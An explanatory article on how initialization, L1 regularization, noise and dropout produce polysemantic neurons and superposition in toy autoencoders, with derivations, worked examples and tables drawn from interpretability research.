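# How initialization and training dynamics cause polysemanticity and superposition in toy models

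## The toy models and the usual explanation of mixed neurons

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated properties of the input. These neurons are a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithm a trained network runs, because they prevent researchers from understanding the network by labelling its neurons one at a time. The usual explanation is that there are more properties worth representing than there are neurons, so each neuron ends up representing several. Researchers worked this out in 2022 using toy models, which are networks small enough to understand completely. Later work on similar models found polysemantic neurons even when there were enough neurons to represent each property separately, so a shortage of neurons can't be the only cause.

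Some neurons in real networks respond to unrelated things. In ResNet50, an image classifier, Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron that activates strongly on both lipstick and wild boars, which *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites as a typical case. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives another example, a neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, with forerunners in Geoffrey Hinton's 1981 work, and notes that neuroscientists call the same thing "mixed selectivity".

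It is harder to say how common polysemanticity is in language models. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. This is a rough lower bound on the number of neurons with a simple label, because GPT-4 may have missed some. The result doesn't show that the other neurons are polysemantic, since a neuron can also be hard to explain because it tracks nothing recognisable, or because it tracks a single concept that GPT-4 doesn't know.

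All of this depends on the word "feature", which has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic paper that started this line of work, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. The first is any function of the input, but this would count "cat plus car" as much as "cat". The second is any property that humans understand, but a network may well use properties that humans don't. They settle loosely on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. Curves are a good example, because neurons that detect them appear in many image models. Toy models avoid the problem because the experimenter makes the data and can define a feature as one coordinate of the input.

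### The tied autoencoder

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The input x has F coordinates, one per feature. The network turns them into m hidden numbers and reconstructs x from those:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is an m × F matrix. Its column w_i is the direction in the hidden space along which the network stores feature i, and if that column is zero, the network does not store the feature. The vector b is a bias, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder is "tied" because it compresses the input with W and reconstructs it with the transpose, Wᵀ. Training minimises the squared error Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)², averaged over inputs, where the weight I_i is the importance of feature i.

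The inputs are sparse. Each coordinate is nonzero with some small probability p, and its nonzero values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This is meant to imitate real features, most of which are absent most of the time. For example, few image patches contain a dog's head.

With five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions, the outcome depends on p, the probability that each feature is active. When the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At p = 0.2 it keeps four, arranged as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. At p = 0.1 it keeps all five, and their directions form a pentagon. Storing features along overlapping directions from which the network can still read them back is called superposition. Researchers at Redwood Research,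 DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results in comments published with the paper.

The final ReLU makes it possible. Without it, the network is linear, and its loss behaves like a sum of two terms:

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i·w_j)²

The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the error that occurs when an active feature affects the outputs for other features whose directions overlap with its own. In a linear network, the interference from an extra feature always raises the loss at least as much as representing that feature lowers it, so the network represents only the m most important features. With the ReLU, when only feature i is active and at full strength, the interference term becomes Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(w_i·w_j + b_j)². A negative overlap then adds no loss because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. A slightly negative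 bias does the same for small positive overlaps.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) take two independent features that are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and store them in a single hidden dimension as an antipodal pair, h = x₁ − x₂. Reading x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h) is exact unless both features are active, when they cancel and both outputs are 0. The expected error is therefore 2p², compared with p for storing only x₁ and always outputting 0 for x₂. At p = 0.05, the errors are 0.005 and 0.05, and the pair has the lower error whenever p is below one half. A fairer comparison outputs the dropped feature's average value instead of 0, which lowers the break-even point to one third. The pair's advantage depends on a nonlinear readout, because the best linear one explains only half the variance of each feature, however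 rare the features are.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition concerns the angles between feature directions, while polysemanticity concerns how those directions align with the neurons. Many people treat the two as one thing, but a small example, which Shi and colleagues also use, shows how they differ.

Take two features and two hidden neurons. Store feature 1 along the first neuron's axis and feature 2 along the second, so that W is the identity matrix. Each neuron responds to one feature, and reconstruction is perfect. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

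w₁ = (1/√2, 1/√2), w₂ = (−1/√2, 1/√2)

The first neuron now computes (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and the second computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Both respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But w₁·w₂ is still zero, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers the original code exactly. There are as many dimensions as features, and there is no superposition.

In the tied autoencoder, the rotation does not change the loss. The output depends on W only through WᵀW, and (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW for any rotation matrix O. The aligned and rotated networks therefore compute the same function, and the loss does not favor either one during training. Because the model's neuron axes are arbitrary, asking whether its neurons are monosemantic (responding to one feature each) is close to meaningless. Elhage and colleagues say that such a model has no privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron"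 for layers that have one.

A privileged basis exists when something in the architecture or the training breaks this symmetry, so that the individual axes matter. Applying a ReLU to the hidden layer is enough to break it. In the rotated example, suppose only feature 2 is active, with value 1. The hidden values would be (−1/√2, 1/√2), but the ReLU sets the first to zero. Multiplying by Wᵀ then gives (½, ½), so the network outputs both features at half strength. The aligned network correctly outputs (0, 1). In general, if a feature takes only positive values, the hidden ReLU leaves it intact only when its direction has no negative entries, and two such directions can be perpendicular only if they share no neuron.

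Elhage and colleagues also name a second route, an L1 penalty on the sum of the absolute hidden activations, which also depends on where the axes lie. Neither route is guaranteed to work. They found that if the hidden layer has its own bias, training makes that bias positive, which moves the neurons into the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged, and the symmetry returns.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* says polysemanticity arises simply because the same vector can be described in many coordinate systems, and nonlinear activations only somewhat encourage the network to use the one aligned with its neurons. That is right for layers without a privileged basis, but in layers that have one, a code rotated away from the neurons is at a disadvantage. The existence of other coordinate systems doesn't explain why training would produce such a code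 anyway.

### Capacity and the kurtosis threshold

The shortage-of-room explanation becomes exact once there is a measure of how much room each feature gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

where the sum runs over all features, i included. It is the fraction of a dimension that belongs to feature i. If w_i is orthogonal to every other direction, only the term j = i survives in the denominator and C_i = 1. In an antipodal pair of unit vectors the partner contributes (−1)² = 1 as well, so C_i = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. Each feature of a regular pentagon gets ⅖. Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity in a slightly different form and called it dimensionality. When they trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the features'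 values clustered at such fractions.

The capacities can add up to at most m, and the theory models training as dividing this limited total among features to minimize the loss. At the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has part of a dimension. It could reduce the loss by more for a feature important enough to have a whole dimension already, and by less for a feature too unimportant to get any capacity. Features share dimensions only between these extremes, and only if capacity has diminishing returns. If each extra bit of capacity reduced the loss by more than the last, it would be better to finish representing one feature before starting another.

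To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues solved a model that is simpler than the autoencoder in one respect, since its activation is a square instead of a ReLU. The target is a weighted sum of squares, Σ_i v_i x_i², and the network must approximate it with fewer squared terms than there are features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Writing κ for their kurtosis, the average of x_i⁴, which is large when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally far from it, the expected loss is

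(κ − 1) Σ_i (‖w_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)²

Again there is a term for representing features properly and a term for interference, but now κ determines their relative weight. When κ is at most 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, it is optimal to give each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignore the rest, though at exactly 3 sharing dimensions can be equally good. When κ is above 3, it is optimal for features of intermediate importance to share dimensions. Specifically, a feature shares if its importance v_i lies between 2t/(κ − 1) and t, where the cut-off t depends on the size of the budget.

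Sparsity raises kurtosis. A feature that is active with probability p, and then uniform on an interval around zero, has κ = 9/(5p). This passes the threshold of 3 once p falls below 0.6, so even mild sparsity is enough. At p = 0.2 the kurtosis is 9, and every feature whose importance lies between a quarter of the cut-off and the cut-off shares. The threshold of 3 depends on the assumptions of this quadratic model and shouldn't be applied to a ReLU network, but the qualitative pattern does carry over. Scherlis and colleagues trained versions with other activation functions and found the same sharp jump from ignored to fully represented for dense features, with a region of sharing for sparse ones.

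### When there is room for everything

When m ≥ F, every feature can have C_i = 1, and this allocation gives zero loss in both models. In the autoencoder, orthogonal unit directions with zero bias make WᵀW the identity and the error zero. In the quadratic model, orthogonal directions with ‖w_i‖² = v_i make both terms of the loss zero. High kurtosis makes no difference, because features don't need to share capacity. The capacity account therefore predicts no overlap between features when there are enough dimensions, and it predicts monosemantic neurons if a privileged basis also favours the neuron axes.

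One experiment by Elhage and colleagues fits this well. They trained a network with a ReLU hidden layer to compute the absolute values of three features using six neurons, which is exactly enough, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two neurons per feature. The network learned this solution, with one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative.

We can't tell from capacity alone whether neurons still mix features when there is ample room, or why they would. C_i doesn't change when W rotates, so it equals 1 for both features in the 45-degree example even though both neurons are mixed. Scherlis and colleagues mention rotated directions as a separate cause of polysemanticity and set them aside. There is evidence that mixing does occur with ample room. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on incidental polysemanticity, in which chance overlaps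 at initialization leave neurons mixed even though every feature could have had its own neuron. Recent papers such as *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) now cite that result alongside the capacity explanation.

The capacity account identifies the arrangement with the lowest loss, but gradient descent from a random start may not reach it. Elhage and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. For their small networks with a ReLU hidden layer, ten features and five neurons, they trained 1,000 networks at each setting and displayed the one with the lowest loss. They report that typical runs were often similar to the best, but evidently not all were. With a two-dimensional hidden space, they had to fit each model several times to get clean results.

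In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the exact loss for two features in one dimension without a bias. Some settings have two distinct minima, and the better one can have a considerably smaller basin of attraction, meaning that fewer starting points lead to it. When it does, most training runs would end in the worse minimum, even though a theory of the optimum would predict the better one.

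Sparsity widens this gap. When two features share one neuron as an antipodal pair and a second neuron is unused, the waste matters only on inputs where both features are active. At p = 0.01, that is one input in ten thousand, while about one in fifty contains exactly one of the two. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that the pressure to separate such features is then so weak that explicit regularization or gradient noise can outweigh it.

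## How regularization and noise push a feature onto a single neuron

Before training, the weights are random and every neuron responds a little to every feature. The entry of w_i on neuron k, written w_ik, measures how strongly neuron k responds to feature i. With 100 neurons and directions of roughly unit length, a typical entry has size 0.1 and the largest is usually below 0.3. So even the neuron that responds most strongly to a feature usually accounts for less than a tenth of that direction's squared length. If two features have their largest entries on the same neuron, this has little effect at first, because both also have entries on the 99 other neurons. The coincidence matters only if training then concentrates each feature on the neuron where it started out strongest.

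In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues name regularization and neural noise (random disturbances to the activations) as two things that can turn such coincidences into polysemantic neurons. A preliminary report by the same group, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the regularization case in detail.

### The L1 penalty

The report uses the tied autoencoder with three changes. It has no biases, each training input contains exactly one feature (with value 1), and the loss includes an L1 penalty of weight α on the hidden activations. When only feature i is active, the hidden activations are simply the entries of w_i, so the penalty is α times ‖w_i‖₁, the sum of the absolute values |w_ik|. The total loss is

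Σ_i [ (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i·w_j)² + α‖w_i‖₁ ]

As in the original model, rotating the whole arrangement leaves the first two terms unchanged, but changes the third. For a direction of length 1, ‖w_i‖₁ is 1 if the direction lies along a single neuron's axis and √m if it spreads evenly over all m neurons. With 100 neurons, the penalty is therefore ten times larger for the spread-out direction.

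This tells us which arrangement has the lowest loss, but not which neuron a feature will end up on. For that we need the training dynamics. Gradient descent changes w_i at the rate

dw_i/dt = (1 − ‖w_i‖²) w_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i·w_j) w_j − α sign(w_i)

where t is training time, roughly the number of steps, and rescaling t and α has absorbed some factors of 4. The first term lengthens w_i until it reaches length 1. The second is interference, which pushes apart directions that form an angle of less than 90 degrees. The third moves every nonzero entry toward zero at the same speed, whatever its size.

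Interference is weak early on if there are at least as many neurons as features. The inner product of two random directions is of order 1/√m, and the ReLU removes the negative half of these products. The combined pull of the other features along w_i is then of order F/m, while the lengthening term is of order 1 as long as w_i is well short of full length. Positive inner products also shrink exponentially during training. *Incidental polysemanticity* therefore drops interference at first and follows one feature alone. The size of a nonzero entry then changes at the rate

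d|w_ik|/dt = (1 − ‖w_i‖²)|w_ik| − α

The growth term is proportional to the entry's size, but the penalty subtracts a fixed amount. They balance when |w_ik| equals

θ = α / (1 − ‖w_i‖²)

Entries larger than θ grow, while smaller ones shrink to zero. They stay there because the growth term vanishes at zero and the penalty opposes any move away from it.

To find which neuron ends up with the feature, we can subtract one neuron's equation from another's. The fixed amount α cancels, so the gap between their entries grows at a rate of (1 − ‖w_i‖²) times its size. This multiplier is the same for every pair of neurons that still have nonzero entries, so training widens all the gaps by the same factor and never changes the order of the entries. The neuron with the largest entry keeps the feature, while the other entries reach zero one at a time, starting with the smallest. Machine learning researchers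 call this a winner-take-all dynamic.

This effect depends on the form of the penalty. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the entries, subtracts an amount proportional to each entry instead of a fixed amount. It would multiply all the entries by the same factor and leave the direction of w_i unchanged, so a feature initially spread over 100 neurons would stay spread over all of them.

A case with three neurons shows the threshold at work. Take α = 0.05 and starting entries of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and integrate the equation numerically:

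| Time t | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Threshold θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 29 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |

All three entries grow at first, because the direction is shorter than 1 and the threshold is low. As the direction approaches full length, 1 − ‖w_i‖² falls and the threshold rises. By t = 3 the threshold has passed the second entry, and from then on only the first entry grows. The gaps between consecutive entries both grow from 0.1 at the start to 0.43 when the third entry reaches zero. At the end, only neuron 1 represents the feature, and its entry equals the threshold, which is slightly below 1 because of the penalty.

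### How long concentration takes

The threshold depends on the length of w_i, which changes during training. But once the direction is close to full length, that length changes slowly, and setting its rate of change to zero gives

1 − ‖w_i‖² ≈ α‖w_i‖₁ / ‖w_i‖²

Putting this into the formula for θ gives θ ≈ ‖w_i‖²/‖w_i‖₁, which is an average of the entries' sizes weighted toward the larger ones. Roughly, entries above this average grow and those below it shrink, and the average rises as the small ones disappear. The threshold no longer depends on α, so a weaker penalty has almost no effect on which entries survive at this stage. It does slow the process, because the gaps grow at the rate 1 − ‖w_i‖², which is about α‖w_i‖₁.

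This gives the timescale. Suppose m′ entries are still nonzero and have similar sizes. Since the length is about 1, each is about 1/√m′, and ‖w_i‖₁ is about √m′. *Incidental polysemanticity* shows, under assumptions about how the initial weights are distributed, that ‖w_i‖₁ goes through three stages, up to constant factors:

- Until about t = 1/(α√m), it stays near its starting value of about √m.
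- From then until about t = 1/α, it falls as 1/(αt), so the number of nonzero entries falls as 1/(αt)².
- After about t = 1/α, it stays constant at about 1, with the feature on roughly one neuron.

The middle stage gradually slows down because the growth rate of the gaps is proportional to ‖w_i‖₁. When the feature is spread over many neurons, the total penalty is large, the direction is further below full length, and the entries separate quickly. The same separation takes much longer when only a few neurons are left. In the three-neuron example, 1/α is 20, and the last competing entry disappeared at t = 29.

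The group compared these formulas with a simulation of a single feature, again without interference, using m = 10⁵ neurons and α = 10⁻⁵. The initial entries had a standard deviation of 0.9/√m, so the direction began at about nine tenths of full length. With all the unknown constants set to 1, the formulas predict that the decline starts at about t = 316 and ends at about t = 100,000. At t = 10,000, ‖w_i‖₁ should be about 10, with only about 100 of the 100,000 entries still nonzero.

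The mathematical guarantees cover only this simplified case. *Incidental polysemanticity* makes no confident claim about how the three forces behave together. With interference included, a feature can end up on a different neuron from the one where it started out strongest. That initial neuron is still the most likely one, but its probability of keeping the feature is an open theoretical question. The paper suggests studying the limit as α goes to zero, where interference would act much faster than the penalty and would remove the positive overlaps before concentration began.

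### The strength of the penalty

This account only works if α is small. The entries start at order 1/√m, and a penalty that is large by comparison shrinks them all to zero before any can grow. Even a single remaining entry p has to satisfy p(1 − p²) = α. The left side is at most 0.385, so the network can't keep the feature if α is larger than that. A smaller α still makes the reconstruction worse. The output for an active feature is p² = 0.95 instead of 1 when α = 0.05, and 0.62 when α = 0.3.

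*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found a similar trade-off, in which too strong an L1 penalty hurt performance on the task and too weak a penalty left the network with more polysemantic solutions. The penalty reduces mixing by removing a feature's small entries from the neurons that feature doesn't need. It can still cause polysemanticity because it doesn't make two features concentrate on different neurons. Its effect on w_i depends only on the entries of w_i, so if another feature has its largest entry on the same neuron, only interference can separate them.

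*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* also compared the L1 penalty with starting the neurons' biases at a negative average value and using no regularization. The model trained this way was about as monosemantic as the best model trained with the penalty, and its loss was lower. According to the paper, the penalty changes the loss landscape to favour minima with sparser activations, while the initial bias changes which minimum training reaches. Features can therefore end up on individual neurons without an L1 penalty. This matters for the argument's wider relevance because *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges that L1 penalties are uncommon and aren't the main reason that neuron axes matter in modern networks. It proposes looking for similar winner-take-all dynamics caused by nonlinear activation functions or by layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales a layer's activations.

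### Why the toy model needs the penalty

A commenter on the report questioned whether the L1 penalty was needed at all. In this model, two features never occur in the same input, so putting an antipodal pair on one neuron doesn't increase the loss, with or without the penalty. Nothing would therefore remove the sharing if the penalty were dropped. The commenter expected every neuron in a network without the penalty to be highly polysemantic, even more so than in the published results.

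The reply in *Incidental polysemanticity* agrees that without the penalty, every neuron would have a nonzero weight for every feature. But the model would also lose its privileged basis, so one could only ask about the angles between feature directions. With enough dimensions, the best solutions have angles of at least 90 degrees between every pair of features, and it is unclear whether these solutions should be called "polysemantic". The commenter agreed that this was a good point.

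The reply defends the experimental design well, but it also narrows the result. The penalty both makes the neuron axes meaningful and pushes the features onto them, so the experiment can't show how much mixing to expect in a layer whose axes matter for some other reason. The features do clearly line up with the neurons, since every weight in the trained networks, with interference included, ended up at zero or close to 1 or −1.

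### Noise in the hidden layer

Lecomte and colleagues give neural noise as another cause of incidental polysemanticity. It is less obvious that noise would favour individual neurons, since noise doesn't directly penalize spread-out activations. The tied autoencoder is simple enough that we can work out when noise could have this effect.

Suppose we add independent noise ξ_k, with mean 0 and variance σ², to each hidden neuron. Output j then receives the extra term w_j·ξ = Σ_k w_jk ξ_k before its ReLU. This term has variance σ²‖w_j‖², which depends on the length of w_j but not on its direction, so a feature on one neuron receives as much noise as a feature spread over a thousand if their weight vectors have the same length. If the noise is normally distributed, its whole distribution is the same in every direction, so it can't create a privileged basis.

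Any preference for the neuron axes must therefore come from the shape of the noise. For symmetric noise, the first place where the shape can show up is the excess kurtosis, which is the kurtosis minus 3, the value for a normal distribution. If each ξ_k has excess kurtosis γ and w_j has length 1, then w_j·ξ has excess kurtosis

γ Σ_k w_jk⁴

The sum is 1 when the feature is on one neuron and 1/m when it spreads evenly over all of them. Spreading a feature out averages many independent disturbances, which makes the total look more and more like a normal distribution. Concentrating the feature preserves the shape of the original noise. (The kurtosis threshold of Scherlis and colleagues concerned the input features, not the noise.)

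Whether the shape affects the loss depends on the output ReLU. Suppose feature i is active and output j should be zero. If w_i·w_j is zero, symmetric noise pushes the output above zero half the time, and the average squared error is σ²/2 whatever the shape. If the overlap is negative, though, the noise has to exceed it before the output changes at all, and then large disturbances matter more than small ones. With an overlap of −σ, the average squared errors, in units of σ², are:

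| Noise on each neuron | γ | Feature j on one neuron | On two neurons | On very many neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +σ or −σ | −2 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Normal | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Zero 90% of the time, otherwise ±3.16σ | 7 | 0.234 | 0.168 | 0.075 |

Two-valued noise never exceeds σ, so the ReLU blocks all of it when a feature is on a single neuron. If the feature is spread over two neurons, the noise from both can add up to 1.41σ, which gets past the ReLU. This kind of noise, which has negative excess kurtosis, therefore favours putting each feature on one neuron. Rare, large noise favours spreading features out, because averaging over many neurons makes it smaller.

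This preference requires a negative overlap or a slightly negative output bias, which has the same effect. It reverses when the overlap is positive, because for symmetric noise the errors at overlaps of +b and −b sum to b² + σ², so a noise shape that lowers one must raise the other. Since interference removes positive overlaps but not negative ones, the negative case should become more common during training. Even so, the effect of noise depends on the overlaps, while the L1 penalty favours the neuron axes whatever the overlaps are.

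Dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random fraction of the neurons at each step, adds noise of a different kind, and it favours spreading. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) cites work by Marshall and Kirchner from 2024, which argues that robustness to such disturbances rewards redundancy, meaning that features are distributed across neurons, and so discourages monosemantic codes. The tied autoencoder gives a simple version of this. If dropout removes each neuron with probability r and scales up the rest to compensate, the output for an active feature of length 1 has variance

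r/(1 − r) · Σ_k w_ik⁴

The same sum of fourth powers appears, but now it multiplies the variance, so a larger value always means a larger error. At r = 0.1, the variance is 0.11 for a feature on one neuron and 0.0011 for a feature spread evenly over 100. Spreading also adds noise to the outputs for other features, which cancels part of the gain. Even so, with as many features as neurons and orthogonal directions, the total error is about half as large as with one neuron per feature. A network trained with dropout can therefore end up with mixed neurons for a reason unrelated to chance at initialization.

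## Chance overlaps at initialization that training locks in

The L1 penalty tends to leave each feature on the neuron where it started strongest. So if two unrelated features start strongest on the same neuron, both may stay there, even when most other neurons are free. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity. In their example, a neuron happens to be the best initial match for both dogs and airplanes and ends up representing both.

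### From one pair of features to a count

The initial weights are independent draws from the same normal distribution, so a feature's largest entry (ignoring its sign) is equally likely to be on any of the m neurons. Two features therefore have a 1/m chance of having their largest entries on the same neuron, which *Incidental polysemanticity* calls a collision. The signs of the two entries are also independent, so they are opposite in half of all collisions.

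Once training has removed most of the small entries and the two features share only one neuron, the signs of their entries on that neuron matter. Suppose feature i has an entry of 0.6 and feature j has an entry of −0.5. Their inner product is −0.3, which the output ReLU turns into zero. The interference term and its gradient are then both zero, so neither feature affects how the other develops. The neuron's activation ends up close to 1 when feature i is active and close to −1 when feature j is active. The network reconstructs both features correctly, which makes this a benign collision. Small changes to the weights leave the inner product negative, so training never pushes the features apart.

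If the entries are 0.6 and 0.5 instead, the inner product is +0.3 and the collision is malign. Interference pushes each entry down at a rate equal to the inner product times the other feature's entry. The rate is 0.15 for the larger entry and 0.18 for the smaller one, or 25% and 36% of their sizes per unit of time. The smaller entry falls further behind until it reaches zero, and its feature has to settle on another neuron where it still has a nonzero entry. Sometimes both features leave the neuron. If feature i also had an entry of 0.58 on a different neuron, interference could push its 0.6 entry below that, and feature i would settle on the other neuron.

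So only benign collisions produce polysemantic neurons. There are F(F − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a benign collision with probability 1/(2m), which gives an expected number of

F(F − 1)/(4m)

This is a version of the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, two of them probably share a birthday although there are 365 days to choose from, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. Similarly, the number of benign collisions depends on F², so having more neurons than features isn't enough to avoid them. For 256 features the formula gives:

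| Neurons m | Neurons with two features | Neurons with none | Features that share a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 64 | 50% |
| 512 | 32 | 288 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 784 | 12% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3,844 | 3% |
| 16,320 | 1 | 16,065 | 0.8% |

With exactly one neuron per feature, a quarter of the neurons end up with two features and another quarter with none. Doubling the number of neurons only halves the number that have two features. The expected number of these neurons falls to one at about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature, where the chance of at least one benign collision is still about 63%. A 95% chance of avoiding benign collisions would take more than 300,000 neurons.

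A width of about F² also appears in work on sparse autoencoders, which are wide networks that researchers train to break another network's activations into features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a certain training method recovers the features under its assumptions. One step of the proof shows that, with at least F² neurons, each of the F features will, with high probability, have a different neuron that starts out strongly aligned with it. In both cases, the network needs enough random neurons for every feature to have its own. However, a width of at least F² is a sufficient condition in a proof about a different model, so the similarity doesn't confirm the formula above.

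Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that adding neurons to a layer in trained toy models made it more monosemantic but took more compute. Both explanations of polysemanticity predict this, because extra neurons provide more capacity and also make features less likely to collide at initialization. Separating the two explanations requires starting with enough neurons for every feature and measuring how the remaining polysemanticity depends on width.

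### The experiment with 256 features

*Incidental polysemanticity* reports such an experiment. The autoencoder was trained with F = 256 and m from 256 to 4,096, and the polysemantic neurons were counted at the end. The count fell in proportion to 1/m, as predicted, and the constant ¼ seemed "fairly accurate". Capacity was never short, so the capacity account does not explain why any of these neurons were polysemantic.

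The agreement is surprisingly good at the narrow end of the range, where the derivation should be least reliable. The formula counts pairs, but a neuron that is the strongest initial neuron for three features contributes up to two benign pairs and can become only one polysemantic neuron. With 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives 64 benign pairs, but only about 40 neurons are the strongest initial neuron for at least one feature of each sign. The formula also ignores the roughly 54 features that lose malign collisions, which have to move to other neurons and may create new pairs there.

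A short calculation, which is not in the report, shows why these two errors cancel. After training, each neuron has room for one feature with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, so there are 2m places in total. If the features that lose a malign collision settle at random among the free places, then the F features end up occupying a random selection of the 2m places. The expected number of neurons with both places occupied is

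F(F − 1)/(4m − 2)

which is 63.9 for F = m = 256. This is almost the same as F(F − 1)/(4m), even though it allows for crowded neurons and displaced features.

The match with ¼ is good evidence that the final arrangement is random, but weak evidence that the initial overlaps determine which features share a neuron. The calculated value depends only on each feature landing on a random neuron with a random sign, and on no two features sharing both the same neuron and the same sign. Features could switch neurons many times during training without changing the final count. To test whether the initial overlaps determine the final arrangement, one would record each feature's strongest neuron before training and check how often the feature finishes there.

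The theory doesn't settle this either. The group says that predicting how often a feature keeps its initial neuron would require knowing how much malign collisions affect the race when one weight is much larger than the other. With 256 neurons, a feature's largest initial entry is typically only about a tenth larger than the second largest, so a modest push from another feature could reverse their order.

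### Whether a benign collision is superposition

The two features in a benign collision form an antipodal pair, the same arrangement Elhage and colleagues found in networks with too few dimensions. It is therefore unclear whether incidental polysemanticity is a separate phenomenon or superposition with a different cause.

Whether benign collisions count as superposition depends on the definition. Elhage and colleagues define superposition as having more features than dimensions, and a network with 256 features and 256 neurons doesn't meet this condition. Shi and colleagues require the feature directions to overlap while a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated error. Benign collisions meet this second definition, since the directions overlap as much as possible and the output ReLU recovers the features. Shi and colleagues treat the recovery of more features than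 dimensions as a stronger claim, which this network doesn't support.

The second definition fits the experiment better. At m = 256, about 64 neurons end up unused, and the weights of all 256 features lie in the remaining 192 dimensions. The features are therefore in superposition without capacity pressure, since the network has 64 dimensions left over. The mixing here comes entirely from overlapping directions, unlike in the 45-degree rotation example, where both neurons were mixed but the feature directions were perpendicular.

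In this model, the mixed and unmixed arrangements have exactly the same loss, so training has not missed a better solution. Each training input contains only one feature, so an antipodal pair never causes an error. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes in a footnote that m dimensions can hold 2m directions without interference if a ReLU reads them out. These directions are the m axes and their negatives. By this measure, a network with 256 neurons and 256 features is at half its capacity. The L1 penalty is also the same whether two features share a neuron or have one each.

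The result is a weaker objection to the capacity account because sharing a neuron doesn't increase the loss here. The experiment shows that polysemanticity can arise without a shortage of neurons, but not that chance can keep a network in a mixed arrangement when an unmixed one would have a lower loss. Showing that would require a setup where sharing a neuron increases the loss, which happens only if features sometimes occur together.

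Whether a neuron in a benign collision counts as polysemantic depends on the definition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes polysemantic neurons as having large positive activations for several unrelated concepts, but a neuron in a benign collision has a large positive activation for only one of its two features. If that feature is dogs and the other is airplanes, someone who labelled the neuron by looking at the inputs with the highest activations would find dogs and no airplanes, and might call it monosemantic.

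### A ReLU on the hidden layer

This autoencoder can have large negative hidden activations because its hidden layer is linear. Many other networks apply a ReLU to their hidden neurons. In those networks, feature j, with its single entry of −1, would produce a hidden activation of zero, and the network would lose all information about it.

If inputs are never negative, two features that share a neuron behind a hidden ReLU must both have positive entries there, so every collision is malign and interference removes one of the features. This leaves m places for features instead of 2m. The formula F(F − 1)/(4m) no longer applies because the sharing it counts can't occur.

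Collisions would still happen, and more of them would need resolving. With F = m = 256, about 94 neurons aren't the strongest positive neuron for any feature, so about 94 features have to move to a different neuron from the one where they started strongest. The theory doesn't establish whether they all end up on a free one. A feature would vanish from the network if its last nonzero entry were on a neuron that another feature wins, and chance would then cause lost features rather than mixed neurons.

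The network can still mix two features if it has some other way to tell them apart. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that it could use context. If two features never appear in the same kind of input, the rest of the network can use the kind of input to determine which one is present. The report sketches a possible toy model for this in a working note.

A small network shows that this can work without negative activations. Let h be 1 when either feature A or feature B is present, and let c be another neuron that is 1 in the contexts where A can occur and 0 in those where B can. The next layer computes

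A = ReLU(h + c − 1)

B = ReLU(h − c)

If A is present, h = c = 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. If B is present, h = 1 and c = 0, and the outputs are 0 and 1. If neither is present, h = 0 and both outputs are 0 in either context. The neuron h responds positively to two unrelated features without causing any error.

Chance could plausibly produce such neurons, since any two features from different contexts might start out strongest on the same neuron. If training kept them there, they would no longer need opposite signs, and the factor of ½ would disappear from the count. But the rest of the network would have to learn to use the context before interference separated the two features. The published count and experiment cover only the case with opposite signs.

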